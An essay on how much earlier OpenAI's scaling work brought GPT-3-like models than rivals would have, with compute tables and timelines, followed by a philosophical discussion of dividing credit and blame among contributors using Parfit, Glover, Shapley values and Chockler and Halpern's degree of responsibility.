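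The same problem arises with blame. The statement doesn't record who decided to leave out the embeddings, who chose the learning-rate schedule, or who wanted to publish the results. As leaders, Kaplan and McCandlish are responsible for the method, but an outsider can't tell whether either of them made a particular choice or whether someone else on the team objected.

Amodei's part is the hardest to judge, because "guidance" could mean anything from occasional advice to setting the whole direction. According to the slightly more specific statement in the October 2020 paper, he "advocated for a broad study" of scaling laws, while McCandlish and Kaplan again led the research. That fits his account of looking for the same pattern in one field after another since Baidu. If he persuaded two capable physicists to spend a year on the project, he may have been harder to replace than the people who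 did the measuring. But neither paper identifies who first proposed it.

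## How large models grew outside OpenAI and how fast rivals followed

If nobody at OpenAI had scaled up language models, how soon something like GPT-3 appeared would have depended on the other companies that could afford to build one, most obviously Google. In February 2016, when OpenAI was two months old, Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google published a language model with about a billion parameters. That September, Google described a translation system that had taken about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. In January 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues, also at Google, described a language model with up to 137 billion parameters. OpenAI did not release GPT-1 until June 2018.

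The table follows the largest language models from then until 2022. Brown and colleagues calculated the training compute of BERT, T5 and GPT-3. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, give Google's own figures for Meena, GShard and Switch. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the compute for LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM. The sizes of PanGu-α and HyperCLOVA come from *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), and that of Jurassic-1 from *LLMCarbon* (2023). The compute figures for Megatron-LM, HyperCLOVA and Megatron-Turing are rough estimates that assume six operations per parameter per token, with token counts from *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023). Asterisks mark mixture-of-experts models, whose parameter counts aren't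 directly comparable with those of the other models.

| Published | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2016 | Jozefowicz's language model | Google | 1 | |
| Sep 2016 | Neural translation system | Google | | 7 × 10²¹ |
| Jan 2017 | Shazeer's language model | Google | 137* | |
| Oct 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.3 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Sep 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 | 8 × 10²¹ |
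| Oct 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Jan 2020 | Meena | Google | 2.6 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Feb 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Jun 2020 | GShard | Google | 619* | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Jan 2021 | Switch | Google | 1,500* | 8.2 × 10²² |
| Apr 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 | |
| Aug 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | |
| Sep 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 82 | 1.5 × 10²³ |
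| Oct 2021 | Megatron-Turing | Microsoft, Nvidia | 530 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Dec 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Jan 2022 | LaMDA | Google | 137 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Apr 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Publication can come long after training. Google trained GShard in April 2020, a month before the GPT-3 paper appeared, so GShard was not a response to that paper. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not announce it until a year later.

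### Why a 1.5-trillion-parameter model can be smaller than GPT-3

GPT-3 is a dense network, so it uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts network contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks one or two of them for each token. A developer can therefore multiply the parameter count by adding experts, with almost no change in the arithmetic for each token.

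GShard and Switch each used roughly 1.5 billion parameters on each token, which was about 0.25 percent of GShard's 619 billion and about 0.1 percent of Switch's 1.5 trillion. GPT-3 used more than a hundred times as many per token. Training it took 24 times as much compute as training GShard and nearly four times as much as training Switch.

The extra parameters still help. Patterson and colleagues say that a large sparse network can use less than a tenth of the energy of a dense one without losing accuracy. But GShard is poor evidence that Google was ahead of OpenAI in 2020. It was a translation system, so people could not have learned from it that a language model picks up new tasks from a few examples.

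Parameter count can be a poor guide to training compute, even among dense models. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Ben Cottier, who compiled a database of dense models trained with about as much compute as GPT-3 or more, does not count it among them. Meena, by contrast, was a small network that took an enormous amount of training.

### Google had the computers

Brown and colleagues left Meena, a Google chatbot, out of their comparison of training compute, which makes GPT-3 look like a bigger leap than it was. GPT-3 took nearly ten times the compute of T5 but only 2.8 times that of Meena.

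Google trained Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, on 1,024 of its own chips for 30 days. At the speed Google measured, those chips could have done the computation needed to train GPT-3 in about 12 weeks. OpenAI did it in about 15 days on 10,000 chips. By DeepMind's later rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Meena's compute was enough to train a language model with about 30 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the largest dense model published before GPT-3.

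DeepMind had spent on a similar scale before GPT-3. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis that puts GPT-3's compute at only 1.5 times that of AlphaGo Zero, from 2017. The paper also repeats rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study, gives higher estimates for GPT-3, at $12 million for the final training run and $49 million for the whole project, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. This difference in what is counted probably explains why some accounts of GPT-3 mention about $5 million and others tens of millions. Google could have afforded any of these amounts.

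### How rivals reacted

The dense models that came after GPT-3 are weak evidence of what would have happened without it, because their makers could read the paper and see what the model did. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up similar models, ahead of donated computing and free software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, and Rethink Priorities concludes that what they lacked was the knowledge that such models were so useful and improved so predictably.

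Karen Hao writes that researchers were excited, their managers much less so. People at Google were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, which Google had invented. Google's leaders later declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. They had passed over Dean's proposal for one giant model, and Hao reports that he grumbled about the missed opportunity.

Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), disliked OpenAI's approach and expected it to reach its limits quickly. According to Hao, ChatGPT later made Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, deeply regret sitting out the trend. In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large models to their research without suspending other projects.

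These reactions were more limited in spending than in number. Huawei published PanGu-α, trained on 2,048 of its own chips, eleven months after GPT-3. Chinese researchers could also copy quickly when they wanted to. *Machine Learning Scaling* describes M6, a Chinese model, as a "shockingly fast" replication of two image models that OpenAI had announced the same year. So Chinese companies already thought large models were worth building before ChatGPT came out, though they may have needed ChatGPT to persuade them to risk the whole company on them.

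Meta's case suggests that engineering accounted for little of the delay in copying GPT-3. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate copy, in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training, and that the final training run cost $1.7 million. Newer chips, published methods and Nvidia's free software made the copy much easier to build than the original. But most of the two years had passed before Meta started.

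DeepMind is the laboratory most likely to have already been planning a giant language model of its own. Geoffrey Irving, who brought the memo on scaling from OpenAI, told Cottier that the Gopher team had begun scaling up language models soon after Irving arrived in October 2019. The team wanted the models for research on aligning AI with human intentions. Irving said GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

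Merton would have called DeepMind's plan a forestalled multiple, a second discovery that the first one overtook. It fits that description except that it was not independent, since Irving came from OpenAI's safety group and the plan's purpose was much the same as Amodei's. If that group had never worked on language models, Irving might have had no memo to bring. The plan is therefore better evidence that scaling could have happened without GPT-3 than that it could have happened without the people around Amodei.

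### Estimating the delay from earlier models

One way around the problem of influence is to start from a model that came before GPT-3 and extend the trend in computing. If the compute in the largest runs doubles every *d* months, the delay is

delay = *d* × log₂(*r*) − *g*

where *r* is GPT-3's compute divided by that of the earlier model, and *g* is the number of months between the two publications.

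T5 came out in October 2019, seven months before GPT-3, and used 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. GPT-3 used about 9.5 times as much (*r* ≈ 9.5), a gap of log₂(9.5), or 3.25, doublings. At six months per doubling, closing that gap takes 19.5 months, so somebody would have trained a model with GPT-3's compute by about June 2021, roughly a year after GPT-3.

The answer depends heavily on both choices. Brown and colleagues estimated T5's compute from its size, counting only half of its parameters as active on each token because of its design. Google measured 4.05 × 10²² FLOP, and using that figure shortens the delay by about two months. Starting from Meena, which came out four months before GPT-3, shortens it much more. The table uses Brown and colleagues' figure for T5 and five doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues report, from their own data or from earlier studies.

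| Doubling time | What it describes | Delay, starting from T5 | Delay, starting from Meena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI's estimate for 2012–2018 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 4.8 months | Language models, 2009–2022 | 9 months | 3 months |
| 6 months | Most models since 2010 | 13 months | 5 months |
| 10 months | The largest models since late 2015 | 26 months | 11 months |
| 24 months | The record for any kind of model, 2018–2020 | 71 months | 32 months |

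The last row is the least useful. The record hardly rose in those years because DeepMind had already used so much computing power on Go. That earlier use is evidence that computers were available for a large language model, so the row gives no reason to expect a six-year wait.

OpenAI also contributed to the trend. Amodei and a colleague, Danny Hernandez, produced the 3.4-month figure from 15 systems, and the figures that run to 2022 include GPT-3 and the models that followed it. Sevilla and colleagues' data include 20 systems from 2010 to 2016, which give a cleaner test because they predate the first GPT. Their compute doubled about every 5.3 months, with a plausible range of 3.9 to 8.5, so the trend was much the same before OpenAI took up language models. At that rate, the delay is about 10 months from T5 or 4 months from Meena.

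The origins of these models are harder to separate from OpenAI's work. Google built T5 and Meena after GPT-2 came out, and Nvidia modelled Megatron-LM closely on GPT-2. Without Amodei's group, GPT-2 might have come later or not at all, and the largest language models of early 2020 could then have been smaller.

A trend in compute also can't show how anyone would have used that compute. In 2019 Google had enough for a far larger language model than Meena and chose not to build one. Its next big published language models, GShard and Switch, both used less compute than Meena. Google's researchers were looking for ways to add parameters without using more compute, and if they had continued that way, they might not have trained a dense model like GPT-3 until well after the date in the calculation.

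However, Google did return to the trend. PaLM took about 22 times as much compute as Meena and came out 27 months later, which is almost exactly one doubling every six months. From GPT-3 to PaLM, the doubling time was nearly eight months. The largest language model of 2022 therefore used about as much compute as someone who had never heard of GPT-3 might have predicted from Meena. Google did know about GPT-3, and might have fallen behind the trend otherwise. But the result fits the view that OpenAI moved the field ahead for a year or two and changed its later course rather little, at least in terms of compute.

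### Cottier's estimates

Cottier asked when experts would have expected a model like GPT-3, given what they knew just before it appeared, and combined three answers. The average trend reached GPT-3's compute in June 2022, 25 months after GPT-3 actually appeared. But individual models often used ten times as much compute as the trend predicted, and allowing for that, a run of GPT-3's size would have been expected only two months later than it happened. A researcher who had trained large models at a safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

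Cottier gave the three answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 percent:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 90 percent range is 5 to 17 months. Cottier admits that this is probably too narrow, since two of the three answers use the same data. The weights are a matter of judgement and largely determine the average, which would be 13 months if they were equal.

Rethink Priorities also estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws, somebody else would have made the discovery in six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. This looks slightly low for GPT-3 itself. DeepMind finished training Gopher about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and would presumably have taken at least as long without that paper to encourage it. But the estimate also counts a rival that found the scaling laws without building such a model, which would have been easier.

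Gopher therefore gives a rough minimum delay of seven months, and the slower of the plausible doubling times gives a maximum of about two years. A delay in that range fits the evidence better than one of a few weeks or five years. A public demonstration could have come later than the model itself, since DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year.

Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months and that DeepMind delayed the Gopher paper by nine, in both cases partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that concern about advanced AI was one reason for the GPT-3 delay, but added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". By that reasoning, building a model a few months early probably shouldn't count for much either.

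All these figures describe a world without GPT-3. Sutskever and Radford might have built the model without Amodei's group, so the figures are an upper limit on the group's effect. They are lower than Ellen's guess partly because a cautious company could have had the model long before it released a product like ChatGPT.

### Two reasoning models on one day

A more recent case involves many more competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI published graphs showing that o1's mathematics scores rose steadily with more training and with more computation per answer. The company did not publish the details of its training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

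On January 20, 2025, a little over four months later, two Chinese companies released models of the same kind, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. Their papers describe similar methods, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Neither team needed the more elaborate methods that many researchers had thought necessary, such as searching through a tree of possible steps or training a second model to grade each step.

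The two companies probably found this simple method separately, since neither could have read the other's paper first. In February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had already published the learning algorithm it later used for R1. If either company had not published the method, the other would still have made it public on the same day.

The teams' goal was less independent than their method, because both had seen o1 and knew from OpenAI's graphs that long reasoning and reinforcement learning worked together. The press had also been reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023. OpenAI later alleged that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If true, this would weaken the case for independence, though o1's hidden reasoning would have been difficult to copy directly. The two releases strongly suggest that OpenAI's rivals could work out the method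 themselves, but they are only weak evidence that the rivals would have looked for it that autumn without o1.

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3, yet rivals caught up faster. The GPT-3 paper gave the size of the network, the amount of text and the training settings, but DeepMind still took seven months to train a better model and Meta took two years to release a copy. By 2024 several companies had strong language models to start from and managers who took OpenAI's results seriously. Training an existing model to reason was also cheaper than building a new one from scratch. How fast rivals follow seems to depend more on how many of them are ready to act on what the leader reveals than on how much it reveals.

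### A six-week delay in 2026

By late 2026, one laboratory's schedule may make very little difference. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by six weeks to improve safety and security. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress by January.

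The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the announcement's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 percent of the delay's length, and adds that the estimate is probably slightly low.

A repeated delay has a much larger effect in the same model. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. If this continues throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Each wait delays the work that would have produced the next model, so the lost time accumulates.

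The 6 percent doesn't apply to 2020, so it doesn't imply that delaying GPT-3 by a year would have set the field back three weeks. Anthropic is postponing one training run while its staff continue other research, and its competitors are training models of similar ability.

How soon a rival would have built the missing model depends heavily on the number of rivals. In an invented example, each rival would independently take anywhere from 0 to 24 months to build it, with every date equally likely. The average wait for the first of *n* rivals is then 24/(*n* + 1) months, which is eight months with two rivals and three months with seven. In 2020 only a few companies had the means, and most of their leaders did not think the experiment was worth running, so the number of serious rivals was closer to two than to seven.

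A new model also has less effect on what rivals believe now. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and would have made that decision later without it. In 2026, no company at the frontier needs to see Anthropic's next model to believe that large models work. But the field had far longer after 2020 to make up lost time before AI became dangerous, so a one-year delay then could have shrunk considerably by now.

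## How to divide credit or blame when others would have done the same

People who agree about the history can still divide credit or blame differently because they use different rules of attribution. Suppose everybody agreed that without OpenAI, the field would have waited about a year longer for something like GPT-3. One person could say that OpenAI is responsible only for that one-year difference. Another could say that OpenAI built the model and must answer for everything that followed, whatever its rivals were about to do. A third might divide the responsibility among all the companies that were ready to build such a model.

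### The difference someone made

Ellen's few years, Christiano's few days and Cottier's 11 months are all estimates of counterfactual impact. It is a sensible basis for deciding whether to take a job, because it measures what would change if the person took it.

Judging people by the difference they made works less well for assigning responsibility afterwards. In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that two people shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made a difference to whether he died. This is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for an outcome. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for his death. By the same reasoning, two laboratories that released the same dangerous model on the same day would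 both be blameless.

Parfit's answer was to add a rule that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The same goes for benefits. To avoid blaming everybody, he counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Parfit would have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but he would also have lived if just the gunmen had, so Astaire is not in the group.

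Sometimes several groups tie for smallest. In another of Parfit's cases, it takes the weight of four people to lift some trapped miners to safety, and five people step onto the platform. Any two of the five could have stopped the rescue by staying away. OpenAI may also have had more people than it needed, for example among the four who built its fast transformer.

An act can make a difference even when the difference is small. Glover's *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish version of his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, describes a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit decides he has done no harm, yet the village goes just as hungry. Glover concludes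 that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm.

Christiano's few days of acceleration are a contribution of this kind. If a hundred researchers each bring powerful AI forward by three days and the effects add up, it arrives about ten months sooner. Some of his critics warned that small accelerations would add up quickly if every safety researcher excused their own.

### Dividing the whole result

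The Shapley value divides the whole result among the contributors. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

In an invented example, laboratory A working alone would produce a result 60 months earlier than if neither laboratory existed, and laboratory B working alone would produce it 48 months earlier. If both work on it, A gets there first and the result comes 60 months early. Without A, the result would come 12 months later, so A's counterfactual impact is 12 months. Without B, the result would come at the same time, so B's counterfactual impact is zero. By this measure, neither laboratory is responsible for the other 48 months.

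| Order of joining | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 60 months | 0 months |
| B, then A | 12 months | 48 months |
| Average (Shapley value) | 36 months | 24 months |

Either laboratory could have supplied the first 48 months, so they share those equally, but only A could have supplied the last 12. If a third laboratory is as good as B, three of them share the 48 months and A's total falls from 36 to 28. As more rivals are added, it falls towards 12, which is A's counterfactual impact. The two rules therefore differ most when there are only one or two serious rivals, as there probably were in 2020.

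Now suppose that success requires a funder and at least one laboratory, and that both laboratories, A and B, are willing. The three can join in six orders, and whoever completes a working combination gets the credit for that order. The funder gets it in the four orders where at least one laboratory has already joined. In the other two, the funder joins first and the next laboratory to join gets the credit, A in one order and B in the other. The funder's share is therefore 2/3 and each laboratory's is 1/6.

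With seven willing laboratories, the funder's share would be 7/8 and each laboratory's 1/56. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for Microsoft or OpenAI. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks money was scarce and researchers were plentiful will give most of the credit or blame to whoever paid.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues for this method partly because counterfactual impacts don't add up. If two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000, each can claim the whole benefit, so together they can claim twice what the project achieved. Newton and Leibniz get no credit for calculus by this measure, since each would have invented it without the other. Sempere also imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, where the first copy does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the other nine would have published anyway,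 but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the total.

The Shapley value is also the only rule with all four of these attractive properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and someone's share of two separate results taken together is the sum of their shares of each.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cooperative work, but people dispute it. One difficulty, which Sempere acknowledges, is that the shares depend on how one groups the contributors. In the funder example, if laboratory A consists of two people who are both indispensable to it, and they are counted separately, each gets 1/12, so A's total is still 1/6. But B's share rises from 1/6 to 1/4, and the funder's falls from 2/3 to 7/12, although nobody has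 done anything differently.

Applying the rule to scaling would require deciding whether to treat OpenAI as one contributor, several teams or many individuals. For the eight people who come up most in arguments about scaling, it would then require guessing what each of the 256 combinations of them would have achieved. Those guesses would be much less reliable than a single guess about when a rival would have built GPT-3.

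The Shapley value can also lead to bad decisions. In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, four people are on their way to save a hundred miners, and four are enough. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives. If the fifth person joins, each rescuer's equal share is twenty lives, which looks better than ten, but the ten other people die and no more miners are saved. Parfit was criticising a simpler rule of equal shares, but the Shapley value also gives each rescuer twenty.

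Defenders of the Shapley value reply that people who have already committed are part of the circumstances and should not be imagined joining in a different order. If everyone else's choice is fixed, only one contributor remains, and that person's Shapley value equals their counterfactual impact. This answers the objection, but defenders who rely on it concede that counterfactual impact is the better guide to a decision when everyone else's choice is settled. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards among people who could each have chosen differently.

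### How close someone came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular person. If that number is *N*, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the winner's six voters has a degree of 1.

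In the funder example, success already depends on the funder, so the funder's degree is 1. Success would depend on laboratory A after one change, B dropping out, so A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason.

| | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Laboratory A | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Laboratory B | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

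The last column adds up to 2 because this rule doesn't divide a fixed total. The rule seems to match how people judge one another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged members of a group in a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted those judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did. The experiments don't show that people ought to assign responsibility this way.

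The scores of 1/2 assume that both laboratories succeed. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's score is 0 because he did not cause the breakage, and a laboratory whose rival got there first would also score 0.

Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which alternatives we may imagine. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we may keep that fact fixed and imagine only that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her degree is 1. If Billy never misses, we also have to imagine that he didn't throw, and this extra change lowers her degree to 1/2. Deciding who gets credit for showing the world that giant language models work requires a similar judgement about which alternatives are plausible. Since DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, it is not far-fetched to imagine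 a world in which DeepMind built such a model first and hardly anybody found out.

### What people knew and what they intended

All three rules would give the same numbers for a careless laboratory as for a careful one. Chockler and Halpern therefore also define a degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility over the situations they considered possible before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

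An imaginary researcher in 2019 gives scaling even odds of working, as Amodei remembers doing. The researcher also gives even odds that a rival will build the same model at the same time.

| Situation | Probability | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling fails | 1/2 | 0 |
| Scaling works and a rival builds the model too | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scaling works and no rival builds it | 1/4 | 1 |

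The average is 3/8. Once everybody knows that scaling works, only the last two situations remain, and the average doubles to 3/4. People who know how GPT-3 turned out may therefore judge its makers more harshly than the odds in 2019 justified.

Chockler and Halpern note that lawyers may also ask what someone should have known. A doctor who had never heard of a drug's side effects may still be to blame for not looking them up. This matters for comparing Baidu with OpenAI, because Baidu's researchers did not treat faster progress as a danger, whereas Amodei's group did and scaled up anyway. If blame depends on what people actually believed, Amodei's group deserves more of it for similar measurements, which seems unfair because it penalizes them for having worried. The difference is smaller if blame depends on what they should have known, since warnings about advanced AI were public long before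 2017.

Parfit later changed his mind about the two gunmen. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) still held that they had acted wrongly together, but he now thought that neither man's own act was wrong, judged by its actual effects. He assessed blame separately, by what each man intended and had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both attempted murder, and each deserves as much blame as if his shot alone had been fatal. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's original view and argues that the difference between right and wrong in such cases lies in the intentions of the people who act.

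Parfit called this the Kantian View. On the Causal View, blame also depends on how much harm someone caused. He admitted that people's feelings tend to follow the Causal View. For example, if he had left a baby in the bath and was running upstairs to check, he might feel that how badly he had acted depended on whether the baby had drowned.

If the Kantian View is right, much of the dispute over dates is irrelevant to what anybody deserves. Whether the nearest rival was seven months or five years behind was a matter of luck for the people at OpenAI. The researchers at Facebook who asked for the resources to build large language models and didn't get them would deserve as much credit or blame for trying as people at OpenAI with the same aims and beliefs. Few people on either side argue this way, and they mostly want to know who is responsible for what happened.

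Professed aims also matter because some donors supported OpenAI, and later Anthropic, on the basis of the founders' statements that they wanted to make AI safe. Sincerity may reduce the founders' blame for speeding AI up, but it also gives those donors a separate complaint, which none of the formulas measures, if the founders abandoned the aim.

### Whether "somebody else would have done it" is an excuse

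Glover's main example is a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the work, but an equally good applicant will take the job if the scientist refuses, so refusing saves nobody. It also costs the scientist a salary and may put someone with fewer scruples in the laboratory. A duty to make a sacrifice that helps no one is hard to defend. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for ethics students, Glover's position is that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong.

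Glover pointed out that if "someone else would have done it" were a good excuse, it would also excuse a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since somebody will always take those jobs. Most people would not accept it from either.

One explanation is that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who reaches a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If Jim shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Woodard quotes Williams's suggestion that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", which might explain why Jim could be right to hesitate. Glover thinks Jim should shoot, because refusing would keep his hands clean but let nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover says one can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot and still think he made the wrong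 decision.

Amodei's group set out to build giant models before less careful people did. Its reasoning was rather like the argument that Jim should shoot. But shooting makes sense for Jim only if the soldiers keep their word, and the group's plan depended on control over releases that it did not have.

The law is often stricter than Glover. Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle of American tort law that a wrongdoer is no less responsible because somebody else also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment and Billy is broke, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. This is a good rule for compensation, since the owner should not lose money just because two people were at fault, but it is weaker evidence about how much moral blame Suzy deserves.

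In practice, the excuse often fails because it isn't quite true. Glover's scientist could do useful research instead, which the other applicant might not have done. Taking the job makes weapons work a little more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle makes it a little less so and lets the scientist criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are tiny for an obscure scientist, but Glover thinks they could have been enormous for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Amodei was not famous in 2019, but he led several teams and his colleagues would have noticed a refusal. People who stand to gain money, status or interesting work from the excuse have a motive to believe it, so they should ask for better evidence than for a less convenient claim.

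### How joining a race changes what others do

Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence falls and more people sell. Laboratories can influence one another in the same way, so what a rival "would have done anyway" may depend on what the first laboratory already did.

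In the example with two laboratories, B alone would bring the result forward by 48 months. Suppose this is partly because B learned from A's papers and B's managers spent more for fear of being left behind. Without A's influence, B would have brought the result forward by only 24 months. A's counterfactual impact then rises from 12 months to 36, and its Shapley value rises from 36 months to 48. DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, so one cannot treat everything it did afterwards as proof that OpenAI made little difference.

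A legal example in Chockler and Halpern's paper has the same structure. Someone drops a lighted cigarette near a forest, and just as the fire is about to go out, somebody else pours oil on it. If the second person would have started a fire anyway, the cigarette did not cause the forest to burn. But if seeing the small fire prompted the second person to act, the first person is also a cause and has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

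Two laboratories can also influence each other. Each can truthfully say that the other is going ahead with a dangerous model, even if each is building one only because it expects the other to. Parfit's 1988 draft considers a version in which the two gunmen agree in advance that both will shoot. Each does wrong by agreeing, because the agreement makes the other more likely to fire. Similarly, a company that announces it will stay at the frontier could be to blame if its rivals speed up as a result.

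Parfit thought that people should hold back whenever doing so has no downside and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same to make things better. If holding back has a downside, such as leaving the lead to a more reckless laboratory, each laboratory has to predict what the others will do. This gives laboratories a reason to seek an agreement, but it doesn't excuse a laboratory that never tried to find out whether others would join.

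People have argued this way about Anthropic's entry into the race. In 2023 one critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mostly because OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner than it would have without a competitor. A defender of careful laboratories replied, much as Christiano had about ChatGPT, that an early product matters less than it seems, and that there would be plenty of competitive pressure without any one company. The critic thought that hardly anyone else was near the frontier at the time. Both were guessing, and only evidence from inside OpenAI could show whether it changed a release date because of Anthropic.

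### Using the same rule for credit and blame

All three formulas apply to benefits in the same way as to harm. If laboratory A brings AI forward by 12 months, the danger and the medical research both come 12 months earlier. Someone who avoids blame for the danger by saying scaling was inevitable can claim only a correspondingly small share of the benefits. A critic who says a laboratory brought AI forward by several years also has to count several years of benefits, including any safety research that needed capable models, though the critic may still conclude that the harm was greater.

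Ellen applies different standards to credit and blame. Ellen blames Amodei's group for making scaling happen years earlier but gives it little credit for human feedback, partly because other companies would have done the same. Ellen rejects this argument from inevitability when others use it to defend scaling. Both judgments could be right if other companies would have adopted human feedback much sooner than they would have built giant models. That is plausible, since human feedback made products better and cost far less than GPT-3. But one of Christiano's critics pointed out that companies were slow to adopt human feedback before ChatGPT, which is some evidence against it.

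People at Anthropic can say that scaling was inevitable and still take credit for safety research, if that research would have been harder to replace. They need to show this for each piece of work. If others would soon have adopted human feedback, as Christiano argues, he deserves less blame for it, but also less credit.

Equal causal shares don't always deserve equal praise and blame. Someone who ignored an obvious danger may deserve blame for the harm and no credit for a benefit they never thought about. Someone who tried hard to prevent the harm may deserve the reverse. But the second person's defence rests on their care and good intentions, so it is just as strong if nobody else would have built the model. Anyone who relies on it has to show what precautions they took, and how fast their rivals were moving isn't evidence of that.
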